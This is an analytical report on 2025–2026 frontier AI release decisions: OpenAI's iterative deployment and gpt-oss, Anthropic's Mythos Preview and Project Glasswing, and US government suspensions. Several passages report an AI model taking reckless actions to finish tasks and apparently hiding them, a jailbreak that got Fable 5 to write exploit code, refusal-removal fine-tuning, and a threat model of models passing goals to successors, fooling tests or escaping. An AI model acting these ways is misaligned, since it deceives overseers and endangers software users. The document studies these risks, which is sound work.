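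OpenAI came to call its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and improving the safeguards before releasing the next one. *Planning for AGI and beyond* and *How we think about safety and alignment* argue that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and that society adapts better to a series of small steps than to a sudden change. They also argue that a developer that holds back its progress will eventually confront the world with a larger jump, possibly with only one chance to get it right.

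The claim about hidden faults has the best evidence. Before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders, it worried most about political disinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reports stopping hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, often in ways it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. Some advertised dubious medical products and others acted out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a trial showed that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules.

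The same thing happened after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Feedback from users helped to train GPT-4. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o that had passed the company's tests.

But a developer can learn from use without a general release. In 2026 a limited number of people inside OpenAI tried a model built to work alone for long periods and found unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, but the episode supports internal deployment and limited release at least as well, since the company found the problem before customers had the model. One failure still had effects outside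 the company.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before a developer has dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". This criticism seems too strong for spam, which a developer can detect and block. It is much more persuasive for a capability that could cause a disaster the first time someone misuses it, because the developer would learn about the fault too late.

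### Small steps and large jumps

It is harder to tell whether society adapts better to small steps. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give governments time to put regulation in place. In April 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT, neither Britain nor the United States had binding rules on testing frontier models, and the American rules were still unfinished in late 2026. Governments made little use of the time they had, but we can't know whether they would have coped even worse with a sudden change.

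The evidence on disinformation, one of the main worries about GPT-2, is also ambiguous. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that by April 2025 OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. People may have adapted to machine-written text, or the fear may have been exaggerated from the start. OpenAI itself isn't certain that adaptation will keep up. Its *AI progress and recommendations* describes the belief that society will have a chance to adapt as one of two schools of thought about AI.

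Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI did this, because some of its new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. Even small steps can come too quickly. When the lead changes hands every seven weeks or so, a government or school has little time to adjust to one model before the next arrives.

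The claim about larger jumps follows partly from arithmetic. If a frontier developer released nothing for six months and kept improving its models at the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, its next release would be about 7 points better than the model it withheld, which is nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The public would see a jump of that size only if no competitor released anything similar in the meantime. The argument is therefore strongest when one developer is far ahead or when all developers wait together. It also assumes that the developer keeps training while it waits, since otherwise no hidden progress builds up.

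OpenAI's release of GPT-4 shows how a developer can delay its best model and still improve what the public uses in small steps. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it in March 2023, so it already had the model when it launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5. The public had less than four months to get used to ChatGPT before GPT-4 arrived, but would have had no such period if OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as it was trained.

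OpenAI allows for exceptions to its argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it commits to changing course significantly if the harms of deployment begin to outweigh the benefits. *How we think about safety and alignment* says OpenAI may restrict dangerous systems to trusted users, or release things the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

The second document also caused a dispute about GPT-2. In it, OpenAI described its 2019 decision as "outsized caution" and blamed an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2 and later led the company's policy research, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He wrote on X that the release had been incremental, that OpenAI had shared lessons at every step, and that nobody had based the release on a belief in sudden leaps. He also feared that the new account would put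 the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait.

OpenAI's posts from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In August 2019, it wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding from a partner, could still change its plan for the full model. This is very close to what it later called iterative deployment. OpenAI withheld most of GPT-2 at first but began releasing the rest within three months.

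### From six months of testing to a few days

A developer may be tempted to test less if real use reveals what tests miss, but OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for more than six months after training ended before releasing it, according to the company's *Our approach to AI safety*. In an April 2023 Associated Press interview, republished by SecurityWeek, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company "did not rush out GPT-4."

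More than 50 outside experts gave early feedback on the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023). In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Because these figures compare two different models, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the six months of safety work before release.

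OpenAI waited partly because it feared a race. In the report that accompanied GPT-4, it warned that releasing such systems could push developers to compete on speed and lower their safety standards.

OpenAI faced the same accusation two years later, when the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (relayed by Chivers in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes got less than a week and attributed the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. One tester called the short schedule reckless and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Some OpenAI researchers complained that the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI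 researcher, pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and that it relied on automated tools and on tests of nearly finished models. Automated tools can do in hours what took people weeks. Testing a nearly finished model also saves time, but it can miss problems that appear late in training.

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4's six months included work to improve the model as well as test it, while the 2025 figure covers only the testers' time. A minor update may also need less testing than a major new model. But the tester's complaint is still hard to dismiss, because several days may be enough to run a fixed set of automated tests, but an expert looking for a danger nobody has thought of needs longer. If OpenAI finds such a danger after release, it can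 at least change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

### gpt-oss and weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI gave up that safeguard in 2025 when it decided to publish weights again. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the plan on March 31 and postponed the release in June because of an unexpected technical breakthrough, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

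On August 5 OpenAI published the model in two sizes under the name gpt-oss. The second delay had set the release back about three weeks. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes the release as an attempt to get off the "wrong side of history" while keeping the company's most valuable technology private.

Anyone with the weights of gpt-oss can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests or to get better at harmful work, so OpenAI would have learned little about the danger from an ordinary test. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI therefore also asked whether an attacker could raise the larger version to a capability level the company calls High, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, a model at the High level can give beginners meaningful help in creating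 a known biological threat.

OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They removed the model's refusals, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker would have technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

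Refusals almost disappeared, with little loss of ability. The model's performance in biology rose substantially, although it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training in hacking improved its performance very little. In both fields, the altered model generally scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

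For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already performed nearly as well as gpt-oss. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the danger but would not advance the frontier much. They had not given the other models the same hostile training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

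The three-week delay was worthwhile because it let OpenAI review the riskiest areas before release, after which it could never fix copies other people had downloaded. But the tests covered only the dangers the researchers had thought of and the methods they had tried, and OpenAI couldn't rely on real use to reveal the rest in time to fix them.

### Whether staying behind the frontier makes open models safe

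The comparison with existing models was an important part of the case for publishing gpt-oss. If criminals can already download something about as good, another such model gives them little. OpenAI also kept more capable models closed, including GPT-5, which it released two days later.

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, argued in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that American developers were settling on releasing open models behind the frontier while keeping their frontier models closed. He agreed that people better understand the risks of models behind the frontier, but thought that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, and that others, such as banks, security companies and suppliers of biological materials, could stop much of the harm.

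Brooks therefore wanted to go further than OpenAI and make openness the default for frontier models too. Otherwise, he argued, hospitals, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies without being able to inspect or adapt it. He would allow restrictions when there was good evidence of an unacceptable risk that milder measures couldn't reduce. He was also willing to require outside tests and a documented decision before release.

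Wallace and colleagues give a reason to doubt even the more modest claim that open models behind the frontier add little risk. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if no single release makes a big difference. If each new open model scored 2 points higher on Epoch's index than the best one already available, a developer could defend every release as a small step. But after seven releases, open models would have gained 14 points, about a year of progress at the frontier. A developer therefore also has to ask how dangerous the model is in absolute terms.

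Keeping open models a fixed distance behind the frontier doesn't solve this, because the frontier keeps advancing. Weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. An open model of the same ability could later be well behind the newest closed models and still be too dangerous to publish. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

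Brooks has a good point that closed models can harm people who had no part in the decision to keep them closed. His standard of evidence is harder to apply to open weights. He acknowledges that it may be impossible to withdraw a model if someone discovers a dangerous capability after its release. Waiting for firm evidence of harm may be reasonable for a model on a developer's servers, because the developer can still act on that evidence, but with open weights it may come too late.

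Developers have continued deciding one model at a time. Google, Moonshot and Amazon have all published weights since gpt-oss. None of their open models was the most capable available, so the pattern Brooks described has largely held. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came only 64 days after a comparable closed model. A gap that short leaves little time to discover a dangerous capability in a closed model before anyone can download its equivalent.

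## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back so defenders could act first

In 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, first to organisations that maintain important software. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The defenders' head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it.

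### From internal use to general release

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model. The company had never held such a review before. Staff began using an early version on February 24.

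Testing then showed how good the model was at hacking, and on April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. No rule required this, and Anthropic said the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models. It was worried about a large increase in ordinary hacking, and rated the risk of catastrophe from biological weapons or from the model's own behaviour as low.

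Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, which is sensible because an intruder could reach the model through any new partner.

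| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Internal deployment | 0 |
| April 7 | Limited release to about 50 organisations | 42 |
| June 2 | Limited release to about 150 more | 98 |
| June 9 | General release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | 105 |

Anthropic had said it would wait for safeguards that could stop customers from using such a model to attack others. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built good enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards against hacking, and the US government soon ordered it to suspend access. The new safeguards were probably almost finished on June 2, since a week is very little time to build them.

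The organisations that joined in June had Mythos for only a week before the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class. After that, they kept an advantage only because Fable 5's safeguards stopped the public from doing some things partners could do. In October Anthropic made this difference permanent with a system of three access levels. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing members moved to the least restricted level, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member.

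### The argument for a head start

The reasoning behind Glasswing is older than the model. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, described an "adaptation buffer", the limited time between a dangerous ability appearing in the best models and its becoming widely available. Applied to Mythos, the argument has five premises:

1. Some frontier models will have abilities that could do great harm in the wrong hands.
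2. Those abilities will spread whatever their first developer does.
3. They will take long enough to spread for others to prepare.
4. Defenders can do things in that time that make the abilities less harmful.
5. Defenders who have the model itself will prepare better than those who have only heard about it.

Toner bases her case for the second premise on falling costs. The first model to reach a given level is very expensive to train, but matching it soon becomes cheap. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep a hacking ability from criminals permanently would have to watch more people every year and would still fail. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion. She does support modest delays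 that lengthen existing buffers, such as the usual lag before open models catch up.

She also wants defenders to use the buffer for much more than AI. Her examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of power grids and other essential services, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. Glasswing mostly paid for finding and fixing flaws in software.

That kind of preparation can help attackers too. When a company publishes a software repair, or patch, an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack everyone who hasn't installed it. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, who runs the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, called a new patch "a complete blueprint" for such an attack. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), his organisation warned in April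 that attackers would gain disproportionately because companies had not designed their patching for this pace. The fourth premise therefore depends on users installing patches quickly, which neither Anthropic nor its partners control.

Toner acknowledges that a buffer may not be enough. It may be too short, essential services may be too hard to reform, or somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

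### Finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them

In the first month, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. CNA reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic believes the true effect is at least five times as large.

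These totals count all the flaws that partners found, fixed or not. Mozilla is the best example of a partner that did both, finding and fixing 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

The evidence on whether flaws get fixed is much better for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Security firms check many of the results, and Anthropic or the firms then report them to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded what it showed in May.

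| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic and the firms reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch those, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or duplicate others and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers don't announce.

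In May, Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for the low number of patches. By convention, finders keep a flaw private for 90 days so the maintainer can fix it, and most of that time remained. By November, the 90 days had long passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% would still be unpatched. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without checking them first, so some never needed a patch, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

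Repairs can be quick. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, presumably excluding flaws that remain unpatched. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a person to check the finding, write it up or start the repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The harshest assessment comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". His count is less useful than the dashboard's, which was 629 on the same date. The 217 come from a separate ledger in which Anthropic lists individual flaws and their status. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and he is right that it makes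 Anthropic's records harder to trust. But he also divides by every possible flaw the models found, and maintainers couldn't fix the 87% that Anthropic had never told them about.

That 87% is still a serious problem for the defenders' head start. Security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November. They confirmed 94% of those as real, so the unreviewed ones probably include thousands more real flaws.

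Some of the flaws also matter less than Anthropic's early announcements suggested. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even the maintainers' figure is high, but a maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings will spend time on the wrong repairs.

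In October Anthropic tried to get around the shortage of reviewers with a scanner that sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves these volunteers to sort the findings themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 whose results he had published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision. Curl is only one project, but if other maintainers see similar results, many will stop reading the reports.

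Companies that own their code have patched flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product called Claude Security, its business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole programme up to November. The product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available. Some of those flaws may have been easier or less serious than the ones Mythos found, but the comparison suggests that having people who are free to make repairs matters more than having the best model, which weakens the fifth premise.

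### How long the head start lasted

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has built two simulated attacks in which a model must break into a network through a long series of steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both. On June 2 the company predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

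An open-weight model came close sooner than that. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that in early October, four months after the prediction, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The head start over people who download models therefore lasted at most about six months from April 7, close to Barry's estimate that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber skills. Attackers with GLM-5.3 may still be somewhat worse off than defenders with Mythos, since a near match in one skill isn't full equality. But the safeguards on Fable 5 don't stop attackers who use a different model.

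Six months was enough for Mozilla and probably for other large partners, but much too short for open-source maintainers, who had patched between 421 and 629 of the reported flaws when Anthropic made its statement about GLM-5.3. The first partners could have used the time better if the checking and repair work had been ready on April 7. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. That will push maintainers to hurry, but it may also expose users of projects that can't keep up.

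The head start may have been shorter still for some flaws. As of September, Anthropic's ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck found that in one case the security company AISLE had discovered and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic's report arrived. If a defender could find such a flaw without Anthropic's help, an attacker might have found it too, so leaving a flaw in a queue for months wastes the head start gained by finding it.

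So far attackers have made little use of the flaws the project found. Garrity tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He reads this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start would have the same result, since its purpose was to let defenders patch the flaws before anyone could use them. The count also leaves out thousands of flaws that are still private, and nobody knows how many of those attackers could now find with GLM-5.3.

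The delay also kept Mythos from most defenders. About 200 organisations had access by June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic sensibly rationed access by choosing partners whose failure would hurt the most people, but small hospitals and town councils still had to rely on weaker models and whatever patches their suppliers produced.

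### The case against delaying only the public release

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published the most thorough objection in mid-2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows its research and its own use of the model. Otherwise, its author argues, the delay only widens the gap between the AI the developer uses internally and the AI available to the public.

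The argument starts with developers using a new model to help build the next one before they release it. If a model eventually did nearly all of this research and had goals that its developers didn't intend, or served only a handful of people, it could build a successor with the same goals. The successor would do its damage after its public release, but the developer would have made the real mistake months earlier, so a safety check before release would come too late.

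The author doubts that anyone could still stop the release at that point. A sufficiently capable system might appear safe in tests, outwit the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company. Competitors and governments would also push for its release because it would be so useful.

On this view, a wide gap has other drawbacks. The public and most politicians can't react to abilities they have never seen. Power concentrates in the company and the few officials who know what it has. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work, and everyone else loses tools that could help people reason and coordinate. A limited release like Glasswing recovers some of these benefits, but the author guesses that it misses most of them and concludes that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

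Anthropic's own account supports part of this. The company allowed one day to review the model before wide internal use, then took 105 days to release a comparable model to the public. Staff used Mythos widely, often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than earlier models had, according to a system card passage in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. In the same passage, Anthropic acknowledges that the model had occasionally taken reckless actions to finish a task and that earlier versions seemed to hide them. Withholding the model from customers did not address this behavior or limit its use by staff.

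The concern about research is less convincing for Mythos. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early claims of large research gains from the model "have not held up". Anthropic also concluded that Mythos did not compress two years of progress into one, the threshold in its policy, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. A model that only helps with research can't easily pass its goals to a successor, but the concern will be much stronger when models do most of the research.

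Anthropic kept quiet about Mythos for only 42 days before publishing a report of more than 240 pages on it, even though hardly anyone could use the model. In 2025, METR had asked developers to disclose dangerous abilities even in unreleased models, so that the public could prepare. Reading about a model is a poor substitute for trying it, but the publicity started a wide discussion among governments and security companies.

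*Beware delaying public deployment* also concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It considers the effect over the following one to five years unclear, because public use teaches people about the risks and equips more defenders. It even allows that the best policy against misuse might be to keep the internal-public gap wide on purpose, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. This is very close to the idea behind Glasswing. The paper's concern is that such a policy would be expensive, would take a lot of discipline and could end in the kind of sudden jump that OpenAI warned about.

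The author's other large concession is that a public model helps competitors, who can use it in their own research or distil it. This brings powerful AI closer and narrows the leading developer's advantage, which the author calls "plausibly the biggest downside" of early release. A developer could block some of this use, as Anthropic has begun to do. Delaying public release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use, and the author hopes that people with that aim will admit it.

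These concessions remove most of the objection to what Anthropic did in April. The danger from Mythos was short-term misuse, and both sides agree that delay helps with that. The author's remaining argument for release is that the danger was small compared with the benefits of wide access. The blogger Zvi disagreed in *Claude Mythos* and predicted chaos if anyone with a credit card could find unknown flaws in nearly all software. Zvi's view was closer to the truth, at least for the first few months, given the number of serious flaws that maintainers confirmed.

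The objection still points to steps Anthropic could have taken but didn't, such as limiting its own use of Mythos while testing the model or telling outsiders about it in February. Neither step would have shortened the defenders' head start, and telling the future partners earlier might have lengthened it. Anthropic will face the same choice with every stronger model, as it did when it delayed releases in November.

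### What Anthropic gave up

Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the delay on October 21 in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had criticised Anthropic over a different matter. He listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to the company, including holding back Mythos until safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as Constantin reports.

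Amodei's claim is plausible, though outsiders can't check how much the company lost and he has an obvious interest in a high estimate. A typical lead lasts seven weeks, so a company that doesn't sell its best model for 15 weeks may give up most of the period in which it could charge extra for it. Anthropic kept some of the advantage, because its staff could use Mythos during the delay and rivals couldn't copy from it.

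Sceptics suspect that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to sell in order to market it. IT Brew reported this suspicion within two weeks of the launch, and Garrity wondered whether the whole project was a marketing campaign. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* makes the same charge about the releases that the government delayed in June, which made the models appealing to buyers because they seemed almost forbidden. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, and its severity ratings were too high. But publicity can't explain the critical flaw that Mythos found in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website, and the library's maintainers confirmed and patched it. Anthropic also publishes a coded fingerprint of each flaw before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later check that it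 hasn't changed its account. If Anthropic had wanted only to advertise, it could have published the same frightening results in April and started selling the model that day.

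## The US government and the releases of June 2026

Until June 2026, American developers mostly chose their own release dates. Then, within four weeks, President Trump offered them a voluntary review before release, his commerce secretary forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and officials persuaded OpenAI to give its newest models to a short list of customers first.

### The executive order of June 2

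The president's order told federal agencies to design a voluntary review for developers by August 1. According to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a developer could then ask whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

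A model is covered if it is good enough at hacking. The agencies had to write classified tests and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models reach it. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Because the tests cover only cyber skills, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently escape review.

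The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before general release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* notes that the partners would then have the model before the public did. The order seems to set no limit on the time between the two releases, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a version that gave the government up to 90 days for review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine attributes this to concern about stifling innovation, and The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* mentions reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called him. Some people in the industry wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security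 Executive Order* (2026). The final number looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long testing takes. It still made a large commercial difference, because the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks, and a 90-day review would have used up all of a typical lead if competitors didn't have to wait as well.

The order also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that stays out faces no penalty, but Levi and colleagues warn that it may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, thought the voluntary review could become something developers were expected to accept. Ten days later, Anthropic learned that the government was willing to impose a licence requirement by other means.

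### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic try to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

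At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. In response to their prompts, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

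Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was harmless. The company found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block many probably innocent requests, and it believed that the jailbreak had unblocked only requests of this kind. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

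Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison was specific enough for the government to check. The company also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. Officials said the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

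A short suspension was defensible. On June 12 officials couldn't rule out that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one, and Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on if they were wrong. But the model was unavailable for 19 days, and it should have taken only a few days to find out whether older models could do the same thing.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had weaker safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. This order makes sense if the aim was to control who used the model, since organisations defending important systems had the most use for Mythos 5 and the government could vet each one.

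He withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It isn't clear how far the government had made Fable 5's return conditional on these promises.

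### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on export law, which normally governs what companies send abroad. One of the rules he cited concerns military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the licence requirement to every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. It adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to bring such use under the law.

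Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the rules for ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but showing them the version that a computer runs does not, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by distilling its answers, but distillation, like recovering source code, is laborious.

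An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Developers therefore still had to allow for another such letter if a release worried officials.

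### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

OpenAI was the next developer with a frontier model to release. Before launching GPT-5.6, it showed officials what the model could do, and at their request it began with a limited release on June 26. About 20 government-approved organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved them one by one. OpenAI made the model generally available 13 days later, on July 9.

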